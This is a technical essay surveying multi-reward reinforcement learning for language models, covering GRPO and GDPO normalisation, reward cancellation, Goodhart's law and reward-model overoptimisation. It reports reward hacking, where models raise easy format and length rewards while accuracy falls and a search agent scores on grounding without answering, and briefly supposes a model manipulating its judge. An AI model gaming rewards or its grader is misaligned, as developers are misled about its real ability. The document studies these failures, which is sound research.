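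| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO's lead is consistent but modest, and the experiment does not show that preserving distinctions between reward combinations caused it. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so GDPO could also have gained its lead by balancing the scales better, as MO-GRPO does. Dropping the standard deviation keeps (0, 1) and (0, 2) apart, but the small model then never learned the format, scoring 0 per cent.

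Other teams have found mixed results when comparing GDPO with GRPO. Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards and found GDPO within 0.2 points of GRPO at three sizes and 1.6 points ahead at the largest.

### When normalised advantages cancel

Liu, Dong and colleagues also give an example with three responses, where one reward is r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and the other is r₂ = (0, 0, 1). Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. They write that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages.

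| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₁ normalised | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |
| r₂ normalised | −0.71 | −0.71 | 1.41 |
| Sum of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reward produces non-zero advantages, but with equal weights they cancel exactly, so GDPO learns as little from this group as GRPO does. The same happens whenever two rewards add up to a constant across the group, because their normalised values are then equal and opposite. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted totals are no longer equal and both methods produce non-zero advantages, but GDPO's are smaller before the batch step. They are 0.14, 0.14 and −0.28, compared with 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for GRPO.

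Partial cancellation is more common. For two rewards with correlation ρ, a second theorem by Ichihara and colleagues shows that each normalised reward has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage. That is 0.71 when ρ is zero and 0.22 when ρ is −0.9. They saw the effect when they trained Qwen with two rewards, one from a reward model that favours long answers and one for matching a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed either score, from 5.55 to 5.51 on the reward model and from 0.42 to 0.44 on length. GRPO raised the reward model's score to 5.81 but lowered the length score to 0.36. The researchers think the model should stay near its starting point when two important rewards conflict, though this also means that the training run achieved very little.

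Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, treat cancellation as a defect to remove. Their method, GD²PO, first normalises each reward as GDPO does, then discards conflicted responses. A hard rule discards any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative one on another. A softer rule computes

|Σ wᵢAᵢ| / Σ |wᵢAᵢ|

which is 1 when all the advantages agree in sign and 0 when they cancel, and discards responses below a threshold. The method also shrinks the update for prompts that lose many responses. In the three-response example, both rules would discard everything.

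Cancellation isn't always a fault, however. If a response gains on one reward what it loses on another, a designer who chose equal weights has already judged it no better than average. The filter also removes responses with an above-average weighted sum. A response with normalised advantages of +1.5 on accuracy and −0.3 on format has a sum of +1.2, but the hard rule discards it. The softer rule also discards it at the threshold of 0.8 that Liu, Liu and colleagues used in their main three-reward tests, because its ratio is 0.67. Near the Pareto front, where most gains on one reward come with a loss on another, such a filter would leave little to learn from.

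The reported gains are small. On tool calling with rewards for correctness and length, the hard rule reached 53.0, 62.9 and 58.8 per cent correctness on three models, compared with 51.5, 61.6 and 57.1 for the better of GRPO and GDPO on each model. Standard deviations over five runs ranged from 1 to 6 points. GDPO did worse than GRPO on two of the three models. With a format reward added, GDPO beat GRPO on all three, by 7.6, 0.1 and 3.8 points.

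### A case where separate normalisation failed

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports four failed attempts to normalise rewards separately when training a search agent, a model that looks things up over several turns before answering. The method, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, shares the abbreviation GDPO with NVIDIA's method. Verma distinguishes the two, but both standardise each reward within the group before combining them. The five rewards covered the correctness of the answer, its grounding in retrieved text, cost, redundancy and unnecessary actions. None of the four runs beat an earlier version that added the rewards into one number and used a reward gate to give credit for good behaviour only when the answer was correct.

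Verma's explanation is that correctness, grounding and cost move together in this task, so improving one looked like getting worse on another and the signals partly cancelled. This can explain only part of the result, because rewards that rise together reinforce each other after normalisation. Rewards cancel when they move in opposite directions, which is plausible for cost, since a thorough search scores worse on it. Dilution, which Verma also mentions, is a simpler explanation. Each of five uncorrelated rewards accounts for a fifth of the advantage's variance after normalisation, so correctness may have had far less influence than in the gated sum.

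The runs are weak evidence against separate normalisation. Verma lists no stopping point for two of them, and a third ran out of memory at about step 213. The successful version also used an extra technique to keep the model's outputs varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation.

Positively correlated rewards cause a different problem, because a developer who scores the same quality in two slightly different ways counts it twice. In Hu and colleagues' three-reward group, after separate normalisation, the two near-identical rewards each have a correlation of 0.90 with the advantage, while the independent one has a correlation of 0.53.

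### When equal influence is wrong

Normalising each reward separately gives a standard deviation of one reward the same weight as a standard deviation of any other. Suppose four ads for one prompt score 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 on accuracy, and four ads for another prompt score 1.00, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80. Both groups get the same normalised scores: 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge's marks shift by 0.01 when it grades the same ad twice, the differences in the first group are mostly noise, yet they affect the policy as much as real differences do. Each point of accuracy also counts ten times as much relative to predicted conversion for the first prompt as for the second.

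Separate normalisation can increase the share of noise in the advantage. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, suppose four-fifths of the variance in the reward with the smaller standard deviation is random error. That error makes up about 3 per cent of the advantage's variance in the raw sum, but 40 per cent after separate normalisation.

The opposite can also happen. In a simulated choice among 50 options, Ichihara and colleagues added by far the most random noise to the most variable reward. MO-GRPO learned faster than GRPO there because it reduced that reward's influence. Variance alone is not enough to tell which case applies. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be a poor choice when reward models differ in reliability, or when one objective matters more, such as safety over style. They suggest putting weights on the normalised rewards, which means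 the designer must still decide how much each reward should count.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly a small reward can behave once normalisation enlarges it. The agents carried out household tasks in a text simulation, earning 10 for success and 0 for failure. They also earned a small reward, with coefficient λ = 0.1, for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the main reward was constant and almost all the variation came from predictions. If s is the prediction score before multiplying by λ, the advantage is then

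λ(s − mean s) / (λσₛ) = (s − mean s) / σₛ

and the coefficient cancels. This holds as long as the prediction reward varies much more than anything else in the group, such as a penalty for invalid actions. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 and found advantages of similar size each time. Success ended at 0 or 1 per cent in all three runs, against 49.5 per cent without the prediction reward. The agents had learned to stay in situations where the next observation was easy to predict.

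Dropping the division restored success to 51.6 per cent. A GDPO-style version, which normalised the prediction reward separately and capped its contribution, avoided total collapse but still finished below the baseline. Wang also replaced the predictions with random scores that had the same variance but that the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4 per cent, so noise alone did serious damage.

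Dropping the division rescued Wang's agents but left NVIDIA's small model with no correct formatting. One mechanism could explain both. When the main reward is the same for every response, the division enlarges any small differences that remain. For NVIDIA's tool-calling model, those differences would often have been in format, which was worth learning. For Wang's agents, they were in a prediction score that the agents could raise without completing the task.

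There are also theoretical arguments for and against the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as an adaptive step size, which adjusts the update to how much rewards vary on each question. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt, and this bound is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Prompts whose responses receive nearly equal rewards therefore get especially noisy updates.

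A reward can also have a small spread because almost every response already earns it in full. If 15 of 16 responses pass a format check, separate normalisation gives the one failure a format score of −3.87, however minor the error. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. For a 7B reasoning model trained with rewards for correct answers and short responses, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 47.8 per cent before training, 33.2 after GRPO, 42.6 after GDPO and 39.5 after GD²PO. The paper's method reached 49.9, with responses about as long as GRPO's. Separate normalisation recovered much of the accuracy that GRPO had lost, but left the model less accurate than before training.

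## How easy rewards crowd out hard ones

In the Japanese translation experiment, Llama drifted into English because the readability reward gave English text high scores. A weighted sum can make a model worse even when no reward has such a flaw. If a neat layout and a short response are easier to achieve than a correct answer, the model can raise its total reward by improving layout and length while correctness falls. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, call this aggregation-induced reward hacking because it comes from adding the rewards together.

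### From equal totals to missing answers

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses to each. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference. The format reward was 1 if the response consisted of a marked reasoning block followed by a marked answer block. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell steadily to 0 at 3,000, the generation limit. All three rewards had a weight of 1.

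| Response | Accuracy | Format | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right format | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfinished at the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same total, which Yuan and colleagues call profile aliasing. This overlap matters because the untrained model often gave correct answers in the wrong format. On MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, it got 86.4 per cent right but followed the format only 47.6 per cent of the time, so at least 38.8 per cent of its responses belong in the second row.

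The next stage is called shortcut lock-in. The policy learns the layout first because the same layout works for every problem, while each problem needs its own solution. Short, well-formatted wrong answers then fill the groups. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2, about four times as much as accuracy fell.

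This fall in accuracy leaves GRPO with fewer correct answers to reinforce. If all problems were equally hard, 9 per cent of groups of eight would contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47 per cent at 0.090. In those groups, only the format and length rewards can affect the update. A single correct answer among seven well-formatted wrong ones is strongly reinforced, with an advantage of 2.65, if it also earns the other two rewards. But if its format is wrong, all eight answers have a total reward of 2 and an advantage of zero.

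The token limit may explain why accuracy fell rather than merely failing to improve. Yuan and colleagues note that long reasoning on hard problems often reaches the limit before the model closes the required tags, so the model loses the format and length rewards. Suppose a model reasoning at length finishes 60 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of its finished answers are correct. Its expected total reward is 0.6 × 2.8 = 1.68, whereas a short, well-formatted guess that is always wrong earns 2.

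### When the average favours the worse model

Yuan and colleagues compared the trained model with the original on MATH-500 and on problems from two American competitions, AMC and the harder AIME. All scores are out of 100.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained with fixed equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 86.4 | 72.0 |
| Accuracy on AMC | 55.3 | 33.8 |
| Accuracy on AIME | 26.0 | 6.8 |
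| Average accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 |
| Average format score | 25.6 | 94.4 |
| Average length score | 56.4 | 94.2 |
| Mean of the three criteria | 46.0 | 75.4 |

The trained model's average accuracy is a third lower than the untrained model's, but its mean score is far higher. A developer who chose between them by mean score would pick the model that is worse at mathematics. The untrained model would have the higher mean only if accuracy were weighted about 5.8 times as heavily as each other criterion. Because the mean uses the same equal weights as the training reward, a developer cannot use it to detect that those weights were a poor choice.

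Yuan and colleagues describe the fixed-weight policy as trapped in a local optimum, which only partly explains its results. On MATH-500, its three scores, each out of 1, add up to 2.65. A policy they trained with weights that changed during training reached 2.72, with an accuracy of 86.6 per cent, so fixed-weight training failed to find a policy that was better even by its own equal-weight sum. On AIME, however, the fixed-weight policy had the higher sum, 1.94 against 1.16, even though it solved only 6.8 per cent of the problems and the other policy solved 32.0 per cent. Optimising the same sum more effectively might have helped on the easier problems, but on the hardest ones it would have favoured guessing.

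The same equal weights did not always do harm. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started out weaker, improved its average accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent. In another experiment, the rewards were a reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores tend to rise together, and all three rose. Results were mixed when models had to answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. On one dataset, Llama's correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8 while its citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7. On another, both scores rose. In one failure, the retrieved passage named Rob Davies as the answer, but the model cited the passage and described a government department instead.

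The training algorithm also mattered. With equal weights on the same mathematics task, Qwen's average accuracy was 54.3 per cent after PPO and 52.5 after NVIDIA's GDPO. Qwen learned the format only partly with PPO, scoring 53.5 on it, compared with 86.2 with GDPO. Adding the rewards was therefore not enough on its own to cause the large fall seen with GRPO.

The learning rate may have made the collapse more abrupt. Yuan and colleagues used 0.00001, and Verma lists that rate as one at which small models collapse around step 30. It can't be the whole explanation, because the policy with changing weights was trained at the same learning rate and kept its accuracy. The main results also come from single runs, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

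### A search agent's rising score

Verma saw a similar split between reward and accuracy while developing the Qwen3-4B search agent discussed earlier. The work was done by one practitioner on a few GPUs. With correctness as its only reward, the agent had levelled off below a smaller published model, so Verma added four more reward components to teach it how to search.

The reward was a weighted sum of five components. One measured correctness by word overlap with the reference answer (F1), and another measured grounding by comparing the answer's words with the retrieved passages. The other three penalised tool calls, similar queries and malformed calls. An agent can do well on grounding and the penalties without answering correctly, for example by making one valid search and copying words from the results.

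| Step | Training score | Exact match on held-out questions | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Grounding was improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding was about 88%, with about one query |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses became too long and hit the limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | The maximum length had been doubled |

The table shows that exact match had already fallen by step 1,000, so reward and accuracy split earlier than step 1,302, where Verma places it. By step 1,302, the training score had collapsed too. The weighted sum is a good explanation for a score that rises while accuracy falls, but a poor one for both collapsing.

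That later collapse has other possible causes. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) lists several search agents that collapsed under GRPO when rewarded only for verifiably correct answers. Verma's agent also collapsed when trained on F1 alone, and Verma stopped that run at about step 600.

The F1-only run is one of four comparisons that Verma considers strong evidence. In another, training on the plain weighted sum did not collapse, but the agent did worse than the one trained with the reward gate. A third removed a technique for keeping outputs varied, and training became erratic. The fourth used a gate with a constant weight and had the worst result of the four. Verma is more cautious about the individual components because those tests are unfinished. The run without grounding ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the one without the cost penalty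 at about step 250, and the one without the redundancy penalty had not yet produced a result.

The fall in exact match is also uncertain. Verma reports two evaluations of one later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, with averages of about 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. That unexplained 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall between steps 500 and 1,000. The example shows how a weighted sum could mislead a search agent, but it is weak evidence of the effect's size.

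The correctness reward may also have been harder to earn than necessary. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked 9,000 training questions against a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia and found that supporting documents were missing for 3,321 of them. Verma's agent also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. If its questions had similar gaps, good searching often could not have led to a correct answer, but the agent could still have earned the grounding reward and avoided the penalties.

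### Could a larger weight have fixed it?

Verma argues that the fault lay in the reward's structure, not its weights. As long as a model can earn each component separately, Verma reasons, it can earn some combination of them without a correct answer, and changing the weights only changes which combination.

Easy rewards do not always crowd out hard ones. If correctness is worth 0 or 1 and two other rewards are worth between 0 and 1 each, a weight above 2 on correctness gives every correct response a higher total than any wrong one, even a wrong one that earns both other rewards in full.

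Yuan and colleagues tested one fixed weighting that favoured accuracy, with a weight of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two rewards. A correct answer that earns neither of the other rewards therefore only ties with a wrong answer that earns both. Average accuracy was 55.9 per cent before training and fell to 45.9 with this weighting, compared with 37.5 under equal weights. The heavier weight on accuracy recovered nearly half the loss, but they tried no higher fixed ratio, so their results don't show whether one would have recovered the rest.

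Even when correct responses score highest, the model may still learn to guess if a serious attempt is risky. In the earlier example, long reasoning finished 60 per cent of the time and 80 per cent of the finished answers were correct. Long reasoning then earns more on average than a wrong guess only if the weight on accuracy exceeds 1.67. If the model finishes only a quarter of the time, the weight has to exceed 7.5. Harder problems need a heavier weight, so a weight that works for most of a dataset can still favour guessing on its hardest problems.

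With a graded reward such as F1, a model can also raise its total reward by giving up a little overlap for more grounding. A heavy weight on F1 limits the size of such trades but cannot rule them out.

When every response in a group is wrong, weighting accuracy more heavily doesn't help, however large the weight. Shrinking the easy rewards doesn't help either, because GRPO's normalisation can cancel their weights, as it did in Wang's household tasks.

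Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested how small a reward could be and still do damage. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.3 more if it was short. They also added a length term for wrong answers and varied its weight. The table shows results on MATH-500 after 1,200 steps.

| Weight of the length term on wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
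|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

The damage was as great with a weight of 0.01 as with a weight of 0.10, which fits the idea that normalisation cancels the weight in groups where every answer is wrong. But one of the two runs without the term also collapsed. If the term had no effect, the only stable run of the five would still be one of those two 40 per cent of the time. The paper's formula for the term also favours longer wrong answers, while its analysis assumes that the term favours shorter ones.

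The wider comparison is more convincing. Lee and colleagues report that all eight runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six runs that used other designs. One of the eight penalised length on every response, so its length term clearly favoured shorter answers. That run ended at 68.0 per cent accuracy with an average of 561 tokens. The one collapse among the other designs happened when only correct answers earned the length reward. Changing the form of the reward can therefore reduce the risk without removing it, because a model can also learn to make its correct answers too short.

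Other experiments also favour changing the form of the reward. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found that a model often concentrates on a much easier reward, and that even a large difference in weights may not prevent this. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold gave better results on the harder one than a larger weight did. Adjusting the weights then had more of the intended effect. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), giving a length reward only for correct answers produced higher accuracy and shorter responses than giving it for all answers.

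Giving correctness a larger weight is most likely to be enough when correctness is all or nothing, the weight exceeds everything else a response can earn, and the model already solves most of the training problems some of the time. If the model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, a group of eight responses contains no correct answer about 17 per cent of the time, so accuracy still affects most updates. If it solves the problem only 2 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of groups contain no correct answer. Most updates on that problem then depend on the rewards wrong answers earn, and the developer has to change those rewards or train on easier problems first.

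## Why pushing a proxy lowers what it does not measure

In the mathematics experiments, accuracy fell even though it was one of the rewards. A quality that the reward omits or measures badly is even less protected. The general principle is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it for control. The better-known version, which came later, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

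### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. Suppose a predictor's score for an ad is the ad's true value plus an error that averages zero. The top-scoring ad out of a hundred is probably better than average, but it probably also had a lucky error. If value and error are independent and normally distributed, the formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives

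expected true value = average + (score − average) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of the value, an ad that scores 2 above average is on average only 0.5 better. Every imperfect proxy has this problem, but it only makes optimisation less effective, since true value still rises with the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls it the easiest variant to overcome because Bayesian reasoning can allow for the error. However, this corrects the estimate of each ad's value more than the choice between ads, because if all the scores are equally noisy, discounting them by the same factor leaves the same ad ranked first.

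Optimisation can also push a model outside the range where the proxy is reliable, which is called extremal Goodhart. In the data behind a chat reward model, longer answers may nearly always be better, so the reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces answers longer than any in the data, and the extra length is padding. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models give long answers to questions that needed short ones. This may happen because the reward model fitted too simple a rule, or because the relationship between length and quality changes beyond a certain point.

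In causal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal only because a third factor affects both. Suppose ads containing the word "bestseller" have high conversion rates because shops use the word for products that already sell well. A predictor can learn that correlation and be accurate on every ad in its training data. When the policy adds "bestseller" to an ad for a slow-selling product, the predicted rate rises without any increase in sales.

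In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals manipulates the proxy. A seller might buy fake clicks on ads with a certain wording so that the platform's predictor learns to overrate that wording. A language model could also do this by writing text meant to manipulate the judge that grades it. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied in 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

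### Attributes that share a limited resource

A proxy that perfectly measures part of a goal can still do damage because it omits the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes and an optimiser whose reward depends on only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on a limited resource, and each has a minimum possible level.

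If the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower one a little without losing any reward and spend the freed resource on a rewarded attribute. That would raise the reward, so the state could not have been final.

For an ad, the limited resource might be space. Say an ad devotes a share *a* of its words to persuasion, *b* to facts about the product and *c* to delivery terms, with a + b + c = 1, and that its value to the advertiser is

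√a + √b + √c

The square roots give each attribute diminishing returns, so an even split is best, with a value of 3 × √(1/3) ≈ 1.73. If the reward is only √a + √b, training ends with half the ad on persuasion, half on facts and none on delivery, for a value of about 1.41. If the reward is √a alone, the whole ad is persuasion and its value is 1.

What the model writes during training matters as well as what it writes at the end. Suppose the untrained model uses 80 per cent of each ad for delivery terms, and training on √a + √b gradually moves that space equally to the other two attributes.

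| Share on delivery terms | Reward, √a + √b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.632 | 1.527 |
| 0.33 | 1.155 | 1.732 |
| 0.10 | 1.342 | 1.658 |
| 0.01 | 1.407 | 1.507 |
| 0 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

True value rises, peaks and then falls while the reward keeps rising, even though the reward measures its two attributes without error. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the reward by 0.007 and lowering true value by 0.093. An early rise in true value may only show that the starting model neglected the attributes in the reward, so it does not show that the reward is complete.

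A weakly rewarded attribute does little better than an omitted one. Suppose the reward is √a + √b + w√c, where c is the share of the ad's space given to delivery terms. The shares that maximise it are proportional to the squares of the weights. With w = 0.1, delivery terms get 0.5 per cent of the space and the ad's true value is 1.48. With w = 0.5, they get 11 per cent and the value is 1.67, which recovers about four-fifths of the loss from omitting them from the reward.

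Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two because the others are hard to measure. Total value rises at first, then falls below where it started, and the same happens for every other pair of attributes they could have rewarded. In the ad example the loss is limited, because a share of space can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can exceed any bound if an omitted attribute can fall much further and each trade gets worse the longer it continues.

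### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how true reward changes with optimisation. Asking people to judge every output would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

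They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n sampling needs no further training of the policy. For both methods, they measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a theoretical basis for the square root. If true reward is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation σ, a policy at divergence K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The smallest such limit, over all t, is σ√(2K). So even with a perfect proxy, the possible gain grows only in proportion to d.

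The curves that fitted the gold scores were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − γ log d)

where R is the gain over the starting policy, and α and γ are constants with different values for each method. (Gao and colleagues write β for γ, which would clash with the KL coefficient.) Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
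| Slope | α − 2γd | α − γ − γ log d |
| Distance at the peak | α / 2γ | exp(α/γ − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α² / 4γ | γ exp(α/γ − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

One caption in the paper gives α/2γ as the maximum score, but α/2γ is the value of d at which the score peaks. For reinforcement learning, the peak's position depends exponentially on α/γ, so a modest change in γ moves it a long way. The peak is at d = 2.7 when α/γ is 2 and at d = 7.4 when α/γ is 3.

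Larger proxies had a smaller γ for both methods, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence that it is more than a convenient fit.

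"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the initial policy. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. The paper cautions that this result could depend on its training settings.

The averages hide how scores vary on a single prompt, as one riddle from the experiment shows. The model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100 answers, it was one about a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. Among 30,000, it was one about a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge. The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement,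 and the experiment cannot measure how far the two differ.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Moskovitz and colleagues look for a threshold in each component of a composite reward.

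Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supply one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could produce. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise its peak by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the results almost as well as √log M, but M and √M fitted much worse. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they did not test a policy during reinforcement learning.

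True reward can peak and then fall even with perfect training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes the exact best policy for a KL-penalised proxy in a model with five possible outputs. As the penalty weakens, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 by the time the KL coefficient reaches 0.05.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. They prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

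The condition is so strict because policies can mix responses. Take a proxy that ranks three ads in the right order.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always ad A | 3 | 3 |
| Always ad B | 2 | 1 |
| Always ad C | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, C half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mixture beats B on the proxy but loses to it on true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Ranking single responses correctly isn't enough, because the proxy must also match the relative sizes of the differences in their true reward. For a single prompt, the only useful proxies that can't be hacked are the true reward and versions of it multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant, or both. Restricting the policies to those that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy, or to those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still contain small mixtures in every direction.

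Useful simplifications exist if the number of possible policies is finite. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A reward for cleaning just the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because gaining a rewarded room always makes up for losing the kitchen. But a reward for cleaning just the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

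A language model can mix responses in any proportion, so this exception does not apply to it. But a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked in training, because the definition counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, including pairs that training would never come near. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition of hacking. The proxy must correlate with true reward under the starting policy, and optimising it must leave true reward lower than at the start. By this standard, a best-of-n policy whose true reward has peaked is not hacking until it is twice as far from the starting policy as it was at the peak, so it can lose nearly all of its gain without counting as hacking.

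### Rare, very large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty limits the harm from a bad proxy depends on the tail of the proxy's error. Here the proxy is modelled as true value plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but with probability 1/t it writes a response whose error is greater than t. Those responses add at least 1 to the average reward. The table shows the divergence this requires when the error under the reference policy has a heavy tail (it exceeds t with probability 1/t³) and when it has a light tail (it exceeds t with probability e^(−t)).

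| t | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the reward's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can get the same extra reward with almost no divergence from the starting model, through rarer, more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies reach arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence, while their true value stays about where it began. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proof does not show that training would find such policies.

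If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, optimising the proxy raises true value as the KL coefficient shrinks, without bound if true value has no upper limit. This result depends on independence. Suppose only mediocre responses have errors, and these average zero. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and as the KL coefficient approaches zero, true value ends up no better than before training.

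El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. In simulations in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), gold reward under a KL penalty rose and then collapsed when the proxy had a heavy tail. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which can be larger than the KL penalty when a very rare response becomes common, was more reliable.

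Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. If a model produced the best sequence from this search 1 per cent of the time, its divergence would be 13 and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. They therefore suspect that the declines Gao and colleagues saw came from errors that depend on true value, as when the features that raise a proxy's score also make an answer worse.

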